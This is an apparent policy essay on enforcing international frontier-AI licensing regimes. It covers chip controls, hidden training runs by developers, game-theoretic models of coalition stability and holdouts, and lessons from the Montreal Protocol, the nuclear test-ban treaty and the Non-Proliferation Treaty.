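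On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times larger. If so, better methods have already made up for some of the missing computing power, as Belfield predicted would happen when members of a coalition withheld chips.

Chip rental prices offer another early sign. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300, the company's top chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Its chief executive said that Asian data centres with Chinese customers now have spare capacity and are trying to sell it in the United States.

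That would fit a sudden loss of Chinese demand, but the first price dates from almost three weeks before the rule took effect, and the second was still 58% higher than a year earlier. New orders for the chip take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which does not suggest a glut. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, so some buyers in China can still get the chips if they pay enough.

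If Asian capacity does move to American customers, the rule will make computing power easier to obtain for American developers, who would bear the cost of safety rules, and harder to obtain for their unlicensed rivals. Supporters of licensing may welcome this effect.

### Models already released

These tools are least effective against open-weight models outside the regime. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, without an account that anyone could suspend. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it, so even someone who rents chips to run one would usually stay far below the limits used in customer checks. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes the computation used to run models.

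A fine might discourage the developer from releasing the next model, and chip controls might delay that model, but neither would affect copies already in circulation. The American government has also slightly limited its own options. According to Axios, the unpublished August framework states explicitly that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

A government can still act against companies that offer a released model to others. It could require websites to stop distributing the weights or cloud providers to stop hosting the model. It could also make hosts liable for damage, as the 2025 proposal would have done. Many ordinary users would then stop using the model, because running a very large model privately is expensive and inconvenient.

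The users who would comply with such bans, such as banks and delivery companies, are the ones regulators worry about least. A criminal group planning an attack would ignore the ban, and it needs only one copy of the model. A ban on commercial use can therefore stop an exempt model from undercutting licensed ones, but it offers very little protection against deliberate misuse. It might also cost the developer little, since a company that downloads free weights and runs them itself may never have paid the developer anything.

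Once a model is released, protection has to come mainly from preparing for what it can do, such as by fixing software before attackers can exploit it. Only a Chinese or international rule could prevent the release of the best open models.

### Developers that hide a run

A developer inside the regime can also break the rules in secret. A complete register does not expose a company that files a false description of its work, because its training run looks like all the others.

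Regulators in other industries handle this by comparing records that different people keep. A developer's account of a training run should match its cloud provider's bills, the chip maker's sales and the data centre's electricity use. A company might falsify its own filing, but would find it much harder to make several independent records agree. More people would also have to know about the deception, and any of them could report it. Egan and Heim suggest paying employees for such reports, as American law does for money laundering.

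Penalties need to be large, and companies have to believe that the authority will impose them. McKernon and colleagues put Volkswagen's fine for installing software that cheated emissions tests at $4.3 billion, about 1.9% of its sales revenue for the year. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. But customers also took more trouble to avoid notice, so stricter enforcement made some of the remaining offenders harder to find.

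Fines have the least effect on the developers that regulators may fear most. A company that expects a secret model to make it dominant could decide that a fine of 3% of its turnover is worth paying. An authority would need the power to stop the training run, for example by ordering the cloud provider to cut off the customer, as Egan and Heim recommend. No foreign regulator can do this if the developer owns its chips and its government protects it. The remaining measures are then sanctions, or sabotage and military force of the kind that MIRI's draft allows.

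### Who pays for the search

Most of the cost of watching outsiders falls on those who follow the rules. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, well over a hundred times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget gave the Treasury unit that enforces their reporting duties. Egan and Heim expect a much cheaper scheme for AI because only a few large cloud providers would have to run it, but those providers would still pay to look for other people's violations.

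If only one country imposed these checks, its cloud providers could lose customers, especially those that value privacy, to providers in countries without them. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run. They wanted the United States to persuade other countries to adopt the same checks, and to threaten to withhold chips if persuasion failed.

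The November rule has spread the cost to countries that have no frontier developers. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, but *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk. The Malaysian government has told 117 approved projects to comply with the American rule, according to Stan. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the government has also advised data centres not to serve seven companies on American blacklists. Malaysia is doing some of the monitoring for the United States and losing business as a result. It may stop cooperating if it comes to need Chinese customers more than American chips.

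Gaps in the register make enforcement more expensive. If tracing the owner and purpose of an unregistered run costs $1 million, an authority with a complete register spends $1 million for each illicit run it finds. With the incomplete register in the example of 40 unregistered runs, it spends an average of $20 million for each illicit run, because 19 out of 20 investigations lead to somebody who has done nothing wrong.

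An authority with a limited budget will be tempted to concentrate on licensed developers. They have known addresses, file regular reports and pay their fines, so checking their paperwork produces results quickly. A search for a hidden training run abroad may take years and find nothing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models, but it had no comparable power over Z.ai, whose safeguards are much weaker. If the authority pursues only the easiest cases, a careful company may be fined for a late form while a reckless one goes unpunished, which makes staying outside the regime more attractive.

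A legislature could reduce that temptation by reserving part of the authority's budget for tracing unregistered runs and requiring the authority to report how many it had traced, so that many small fines would not be mistaken for success.

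## How many holdouts a regime can bear

An authority that can't catch or punish every outsider needs enough developers to comply willingly, and each developer's willingness depends partly on how many others comply. Economists have studied the same problem among firms that fix prices and countries that limit pollution. Their models show how many participants an agreement can keep and how many holdouts it can survive.

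### The test for a stable group

Most of these models use a test from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). The paper describes an industry in which some firms form a cartel and cut output to raise the price, while the others stay out and sell as much as they like at the higher price. Every firm earns more than it would without a cartel, but outsiders always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler noticed the same thing about mergers in 1950, writing that their promoters get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

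A cartel can still hold together, because a member that leaves weakens it and lowers the price for everyone, including itself. Let M(k) be what each member earns when the cartel has k members, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- O(k − 1) ≤ M(k), so no member gains by leaving.
- M(k + 1) ≤ O(k), so no outsider gains by joining.

D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that when an industry has a finite number of identical firms, at least one size of cartel always meets both conditions, though it may be small. In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three firms, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. Economists who model treaties still use this test, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains.

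### Ten identical developers

Suppose there are ten identical developers, which could be companies considering a voluntary scheme or countries considering a treaty. Each one that complies loses 3.5 and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten comply, each ends up with 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But a developer that complied by itself would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so none will comply alone.

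Four is the smallest number of members that can gain by complying, and each receives a payoff of 0.5. It is also the only stable size for a regime in which anyone complies. If one of the four leaves, the remaining three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. If one of five leaves, the other four continue, and the leaver's payoff rises from 1.5 to 4. Members of any larger regime have the same reason to leave.

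This regime can therefore bear six holdouts, but only because it achieves so little. The ten developers together get 26, compared with 65 if they all complied. The stable size doesn't depend on how many developers there are, so with a hundred of them it would still be four. It does depend on the cost of complying:

| Cost of complying | Stable number of members | Total payoff at that size | Total payoff if all ten comply | Share achieved |
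|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 | 80% |

Counterintuitively, the regime is smaller when compliance is less burdensome, because fewer members are needed to make compliance worthwhile. If two are enough, a third can leave without ending the regime, so it does. The regime is large only when compliance is so burdensome that there is little to gain from it.

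Barrett (1994) similarly concluded, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, that treaties no outside body can enforce do little good when many countries share the resource. Barrett's report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, *The economics of international agreements*, gives an example with ten identical countries. Treaty members choose their pollution cuts to maximise their joint benefit, so each new member leads all the other members to cut more.

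Without a treaty, each country cuts 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800. The stable treaty has three members, which cut 120 units each and get 4,600, while outsiders still cut 40 and get 6,200. A fourth country would lose by joining, because its net benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600. The world's net benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200 under the treaty, but it would be 200,000 if every country took part, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

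The number three depends on Barrett's assumptions about costs and benefits. With other assumptions, he found that anywhere from none of the countries to all of them would join. But he still found that a treaty among many countries can't do much, because each departure harms the others too little for them to respond strongly.

Frontier AI may be easier to govern than pollution in this respect. Barrett also found that when only a few countries matter, an effective treaty can last and may do a lot of good. If the United States and China are the only countries that can build the most dangerous models, a stable group of two or three could include everyone who matters. This advantage would disappear if many more countries could build them too.

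### Threats that members won't carry out

A treaty can set the number of participants it needs before it takes effect, which economists call a minimum participation threshold. Suppose the ten developers agree that nobody has to comply unless all ten do. In theory, this makes full participation stable, because a developer's payoff would fall from 6.5 to 0 if it left.

When nine have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine get nothing if they keep to their rule but 5.5 each if they go ahead anyway. A holdout that expects them to go ahead will stay out and get 9. A high threshold therefore works only if the members are willing to abandon a regime that would still benefit them.

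Repeated dealings run into the same problem. If countries meet every year and care enough about the future, a threat to stop cooperating forever after one of them cheats could keep any number of them cooperating. But once a country had cheated, they would all do better by renegotiating and resuming cooperation, and a country considering cheating would know this. Later in the FAO report, Barrett allowed only threats that countries would be willing to carry out, and this limited how many could sustain full cooperation. In one set of calculations, the limit rises from 67 countries to 102, but the gains from cooperating fall by more than half.

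### Penalties and the tipping point

Members can also hold a regime together by penalising outsiders. The simplest penalty is a fixed fine, which a government can impose on companies within its reach. A developer that stops complying saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 it got from its own care, so it gains 2.5. Any fine above 2.5 therefore keeps all ten developers in. Such a fine works however many others comply, so a company that pays it instead of complying doesn't give anyone else a reason to leave.

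No common authority can fine countries, so the penalty for staying out of a treaty comes from its members, who might refuse to sell chips to outsiders or close their markets to them. The penalty grows as more countries join. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider.

| Members so far | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Its payoff if it joins | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
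| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Stays out |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Doesn't mind either way |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Joins |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Joins |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Joins |

The regime now has a tipping point at five members. With fewer, outsiders stay out, and with more, they join until everyone is in. A regime with exactly five is fragile because a member could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by leaving.

If three developers refuse to join whatever the penalty, each of the other seven still has a reason to stay, since leaving would lower its payoff from 3.5 to 3. With four such holdouts, each of the six members would do equally well by staying or leaving. With five, one member would leave and the regime would shrink to four.

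That answer depends heavily on the size of the penalty. The regime could bear no holdouts at a penalty of 0.3 per member, two at 0.4, and four at 0.6.

A minimum participation threshold is much more useful in a regime like this. If the treaty takes effect only once seven countries have joined, each can sign without taking on any obligations until then, and afterwards none of them wants to leave, so no country has to make a threat it wouldn't carry out. A threshold of ten would give every country a veto, while a regime that took effect with four members would stay at four.

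### Nordhaus's climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested penalties using data on real economies. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and modeled every combination of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. The coalition always collapsed, even when a simulation began with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

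At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 1% tariff left six regions outside the club, but a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all of them. In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club that includes all the other high-income countries. Joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but with a 4% tariff it would be $44.1 billion better off inside.

High carbon prices were much harder to sustain. At $50 a ton, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred paying even a 10% tariff to joining. With so few members, the tariff covered little of an outsider's trade and did it little harm, as in the ten-developer regime below its tipping point. At moderate tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower average carbon price than the $50 target.

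Governments drafting licence conditions for AI could face the same choice. A demanding international standard might attract so few countries that it does less good than a moderate one. But a moderate standard still has to be strict enough to prevent the harm it targets.

Countries also have more reason to carry out a threat of tariffs than a threat of chip controls. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff raises the income of the countries that impose it. A country that refuses to sell chips loses the sales, so it may be tempted to make exceptions, and an outsider that expects exceptions has less to fear. Even so, Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade penalties may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

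Members could pay outsiders to join instead, but this tends to cause trouble later. In the regime of four without penalties, a fifth developer would lose 2.5 by joining and give the existing members a total benefit of 4. The members could pay it 3 and still gain 1 in total. But the newcomer would then have 4.5 while each founder had 0.75, and every founder would wish it had waited for an offer.

Nordhaus leaves payments out of the model for a related reason. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree on a new split that gives them 110 each and the third 80, and two regions can undo any other split in the same way. An agreement that offers countries shared computing clusters or technical help to join, as MIRI's draft does, will be more stable if every member gets the same terms, whenever it joins.

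### When safety needs a set number of developers

So far we have assumed that each developer that complies adds the same amount of safety. The answer changes if there is no safety benefit until enough developers comply. Suppose each developer gets a benefit of 10 if that threshold is met and nothing otherwise, and compliance still costs 3.5.

If safety requires all ten developers to comply, as in a weakest-link problem, full participation is stable without any penalty, because a developer that left would see its own payoff fall from 6.5 to 0. But one developer that refuses to join whatever the others do is enough to end the regime, since the other nine would bear the burden of complying and get no safety in return.

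If any eight of the ten developers are enough, the regime can bear two holdouts. Each holdout gets 10 while each member gets 6.5, so every developer would like to be a holdout. If all ten complied at first, two could leave without doing any harm. The room for two holdouts is therefore a poor safety margin, since free riders will tend to use it up. After that, a single secret violation would remove the benefit for everyone.

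A regulator who wanted to keep a ninth developer as a backup would have to penalise outsiders by more than 3.5. While the other eight comply, the ninth developer's care adds nothing, so leaving saves it the full cost of that care.

| How safety depends on compliance | Stable number of members without penalties | Committed holdouts it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer adds 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Needs any eight | 8 | 2 |
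| Needs all ten | 10 | 0 |

In the last two cases, a regime may also fail to start unless developers have some assurance, such as a public register of members, that the others will comply.

### Experiments with a danger threshold

Developers can coordinate on eight or ten only if they know which number they need. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that when countries know where a catastrophe begins and have enough to gain by avoiding it, the catastrophe can be the penalty that holds a treaty together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when that point is uncertain.

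Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany took part in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips, with up to ten available at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips to reach a danger threshold, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would lose their own money.

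In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips. If every student bought 15, each went home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but they didn't have to keep to either.

In other versions, the students knew only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips, or that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A computerised spinning wheel determined the exact figure after they had bought their chips.

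| Threshold | Loss for each student | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when students were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay, but not when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. With a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, about four in five bought fewer. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 166 chips on average, but bought less than half that.

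In both groups that failed with a known threshold, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Yet if two students had announced that they would buy nothing, the other eight could still have reached 150 chips by buying 18 or 19 each, at a cost of €9 or €10, to avoid losing €15. The groups failed because the others learned about the shortfall only after they had made their own purchases. A regime may likewise be able to withstand known holdouts and still fail because of one secret violator.

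Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. They predicted it by comparing a chip's net cost with its benefit. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. The benefit equals the net cost when the range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

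The results for 500 students, 100 in each version, closely matched the prediction:

| Possible threshold | Width of range | Result in ten groups | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
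| 100 to 200 | 100 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

The figures for the known threshold and for the widest range are the same as in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably report the same groups for those conditions. The evidence on where cooperation breaks down comes from the three ranges in between.

Later experiments also found that coordination fails when the threshold is uncertain. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

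AI developers are almost certainly like the students given a wide range, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. If the experiments are a guide, warning developers that catastrophe is somewhere ahead won't be enough to keep them in a regime, so the regime will need penalties. Better tests of dangerous abilities might help only once they were precise, since halving the students' uncertainty from 100 chips to 50 would still have left it far above 15.8.

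The experiments were very unlike real negotiations, though. The students were equals who chose once and stood to lose €15, while governments bargain for years, can watch one another, and differ greatly in what they could contribute.

### Developers of unequal size

Real AI developers are very unequal too, so the number of holdouts a regime can tolerate depends on which developers hold out. Suppose three leading developers each give everyone a benefit of 3 by complying, at a burden of 3.5 to themselves. Thirty small developers together provide the remaining benefit of 1, so each adds only about 0.03.

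A rule that let up to 10% of developers stay out would exempt three of the 33. If those were the three leaders, the benefit would fall from 10 to 1. A rule that tolerated losing 10% of the benefit could exempt all thirty small developers but not even one leader, because losing one leader does three times as much damage as losing all the small developers together.

Inequality among developers also makes a regime easier to sustain. Without any penalty, two leaders form a stable pair with a payoff of 2.5 each. The third leader gets 6 by staying out, which is the benefit the pair already provides, and 5.5 by joining, so a penalty just above 0.5 is enough to make it join. With ten identical developers, the penalty had to be above 2.5. The penalty can be lower here because a leader benefits more from its own care and so gives up less by complying.

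Nordhaus found a similar effect among countries of different sizes. In the simplest version of the model, countries acting alone make a fraction of the ideal effort. That fraction is the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy. It is 10% for ten equal countries and about 12% for the world's actual economies. It would be 27% for an industry in which three developers have 30% each and thirty share the rest.

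This figure is probably too optimistic for companies. A country with 30% of the world economy would suffer roughly 30% of the economic damage from a global disaster, but a company with 30% of the AI industry would not. Governments therefore have more reason than companies to care about the harm, which is an argument for basing an international regime on agreements between countries.

A fixed list of leading developers would soon go out of date, since outsiders are only months behind. A limit on holdouts should therefore be based on what outsiders can do. Members might agree, for example, that the agreement is worth keeping as long as no outsider has a model less than a year behind the best at designing pathogens, or enough chips to train one within a year. If an outsider crossed that line, members would have to tighten controls, offer it better terms or reconsider the agreement.

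MIRI's draft already sets a limit of this kind by allowing clusters of 16 unmonitored H100 chips, which are too few to finish a banned training run quickly. But 63 owners of such clusters would together have about 1,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 12 days if they could link the chips efficiently. A regime that limits what each outsider may have therefore also needs to limit what outsiders could do together.

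### No empirical number for AI

No study found so far, including those from 2025 and 2026, gives an empirical figure for how many holdouts an AI regime can bear. Recent work on AI treaties contains some theory, along with judgements about which countries matter most.

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China, if worried enough about superintelligence, could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise expects that if leading states such as these two joined, others would have a powerful incentive to sign. Applied to the ten-developer example, both assume that the two largest members would be enough to pass the tipping point. Neither estimates the penalties and benefits needed to test this assumption.

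Aarne and Petrie's two-player model covers how much the first country to break an agreement would gain, not how many countries could stay out.

To estimate how many holdouts a regime can bear, researchers would need to know what compliance costs each developer, how heavily members can penalise outsiders, and how much each developer's compliance reduces the danger. They could start estimating the first two now. For example, they could measure costs by the sales that companies lose during a 30-day review, and penalties by the value of access to European customers and American chips.

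The answer depends most on the reduction in danger, which is much harder to measure. With the same ten developers and the same cost of compliance, a regime without penalties could bear six holdouts, two or none, depending only on how the developers' care combined to make everyone safe.

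## How other agreements have fared with holdouts

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The treaty banning nuclear tests has never taken effect, because 44 specific countries must ratify it and only 35 have. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but four nuclear-armed countries are outside it. Since 2009, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA have competed with companies that don't.

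### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 a group of mostly rich countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The protocol would take effect once at least eleven members, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. They did so in time for it to start on 1 January 1989.

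Because the rule counted consumption, the many countries that used almost no CFCs couldn't delay the start, and no country could block it alone unless it used more than a third of the world's supply. If three AI developers each had 30% of the computing power and seven small ones shared the rest, the same rule applied to computing power would let the regime start without one of the top three, since the other nine would have 70%. That gap could be more dangerous than a missing 30% of a pollutant, which does roughly 30% of the damage, because the missing developer might be the one that causes the catastrophe.

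The most important early holdouts from the Montreal Protocol were China and India, which expected to need many refrigerators. Members offered developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 they agreed to set up a fund to pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol also made staying out expensive. Under its original trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. They also had to list products containing CFCs and then stop importing those products from non-members. A country that stayed out could therefore make CFC refrigerators for its own people but would lose its customers in member countries. Later amendments stopped all members from exporting CFCs to non-members.

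A non-member that followed the rules and reported its data could trade freely, so the penalty depended on compliance rather than membership. Members also had to enforce the limits against their own exporters. According to UNEP's *Decision XXII/16*, South Korea broke the rules in 2008 and 2009 by exporting 55 tonnes of a related group of chemicals to a country that hadn't accepted the amendment covering them. South Korea then stopped those exports.

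The Montreal Protocol had 170 member states by 2000 (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*), and in 2009 it became the first United Nations treaty that every country had ratified.

### Trade limits or cheap substitutes?

One explanation for this success is that giving up CFCs was easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to reasonable substitutes, strong scientific agreement and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Some influential states would have gained by giving up CFCs even if no other country did. If these conditions fully explain the success, the protocol provides little evidence about holdouts, because hardly any country had a good reason to stay out.

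In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) tested the claim that substitutes for CFCs were ready before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. She compared 14 molecules that experts considered the best replacements with molecules that had similar industrial uses but were unrelated to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the trend was flat. After the signing, patents on them rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method put the rise at about 135%.

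Patents climbed gradually over several years after the signing, which suggests that companies hadn't been hiding finished inventions until the agreement made them valuable. If they had, patents should have jumped immediately. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, but companies didn't know whether the molecules were toxic, how they behaved or how to make existing equipment work with them.

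The patents explain why costs fell, but not why countries joined. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the dates on which countries ratified to estimate whether each new member made others more or less eager to follow. Dugoua reports Wagner's conclusion that the trade measures promoted full participation, and Barrett had argued in 1999 that they solved the enforcement problem. According to Brack, some negotiators thought the main aim of the trade measures was to bring countries in, while others thought it was to stop factories from moving to countries outside the agreement.

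Trade limits and cheap substitutes probably reinforced each other. A company that could escape the rules by moving abroad would have had little reason to spend money on a new coolant. Once companies had made that investment, compliance became cheaper, and members could agree on a complete phase-out. The effect of the trade limits is hard to isolate, though, because there is no comparison case without them and the fund for developing countries arrived at about the same time.

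Some of this would carry over to AI. A developer that needs foreign customers or foreign chips is in much the same position as a refrigerator maker in 1990. A modest but binding rule could also lead developers to find cheaper ways to test and secure models, which would make a stricter rule easier to accept later.

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent for AI licences that require precautions than for a halt, because a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. A developer required to test its model before release can likewise still sell it afterwards, but one held below a ceiling on capability has to give up the more capable model it wanted.

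The Montreal Protocol also threatened to bar products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 members decided that this was not feasible, because inspectors could find no trace of CFCs in the finished product. Trager and colleagues' proposal to ban goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country would face the same difficulty, since a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a shoe which model helped to design it.

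### The test-ban treaty's list of 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators wanted every country that might build a bomb to be bound from the start, so they required 44 listed states to ratify it before it could take effect. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these were the states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

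A 179th country ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2026, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). More than 90% of the world's countries support the treaty, but it still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 that must ratify it before it can take effect. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* names them as China, North Korea, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Seven of them have nuclear weapons, and Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed countries among the 179.

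Requiring all 44 to ratify was always likely to fail because the list was so long. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10%. Even at 99% each, it would be 64%.

Each state's chance of ratifying also depended on the others, because the holdouts gave one another reasons to wait. The United States Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and some other states have tied their decision to the American one. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

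Nevertheless, testing almost stopped. Countries had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, over half of them American. The United States has not tested since 1992 or China since 1996. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, each held a short series of tests in 1998, and North Korea, also a non-signatory, tested between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*).

The treaty's monitoring network also went ahead, and can detect all but very small explosions. In *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, October 2026), Daryl Kimball called the network more effective than the treaty's negotiators had envisioned and said no state was openly violating the ban.

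It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty. The United States had data from more than a thousand explosions and could design weapons partly by computer, so it had less to gain from another test than a rival with fewer results. Kimball expects an American test would set off a chain of tests by others. Rivals might be glad to test, which makes this threat easier to believe than a treaty member's threat to abandon cooperation.

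That restraint is now under strain. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing late in 2025. In 2026 American officials accused China of setting off a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. The network's data from that day are inconclusive. Inspectors could settle the matter by visiting the site at short notice, but they have no right to do so until the treaty takes effect.

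A looser rule for entry into force would not have solved this. If the treaty had taken effect with, say, 60 countries, inspectors could have visited those 60, but Lop Nur would still have been closed to them because China hasn't ratified the treaty and so isn't bound by it. A rule based on each country's share of past tests, like Montreal's rule on consumption, would not have got around the US Senate either. The United States had carried out more than half of all tests, so if the rule had required ratification by countries responsible for two-thirds of them, the treaty could not have taken effect without it.

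Members built and ran a monitoring system without waiting for the holdouts, and governments could likewise begin checking large data centres while they negotiate what to forbid in AI. The informal halt to nuclear testing is a weaker precedent, because old nuclear powers gain little from another test, while a developer that trains a larger model may get a better product within months. Training runs also can't be detected with seismometers, as nuclear explosions can.

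### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its armed outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and requires the rest to do without them. About 190 countries belong, though the exact number depends on whether North Korea is counted, since the other members have never formally settled its status. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and have nuclear weapons. By common estimates, those three and North Korea together had about 490 of the world's roughly 12,200 warheads in 2025, or 4%.

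In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason, because many countries could rely on an ally's weapons or didn't want their own, but the countries outside the treaty plainly didn't cause it to collapse.

Members made it harder for other countries to copy the holdouts. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and since 1992 they have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries that don't accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. This slowed countries that were trying to build nuclear weapons, but it could not disarm those that already had them.

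The suppliers also made an exception. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded them to let India buy reactors and fuel even though it still refused to join the treaty. In return, India placed some of its reactors under inspection, but it kept its weapons. Other countries could conclude that an outsider that matters enough to the members and holds out long enough will eventually get much of what membership offers. An AI coalition that withheld chips from a large, friendly holdout would face the same pressure to make an exception.

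North Korea presented a different problem because it had been a member. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and does not require it to give up what it built while it belonged. To address this, MIRI's draft AI agreement would require a country to dismantle its chip clusters before leaving.

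Iran may be next. Its officials complain that the United States and Israel attacked nuclear sites that were under international inspection. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), this was largely because the American delegation insisted on wording about Iran's nuclear ambitions that Iran would not accept. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the two earlier failures were also caused by a single regional dispute, so the deadlock need not mean that members in general have lost faith in the treaty.

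In September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that Iranian lawmakers had submitted a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that by 23 November several drafts were waiting for a decision from the country's leadership, so Iran was still a member.

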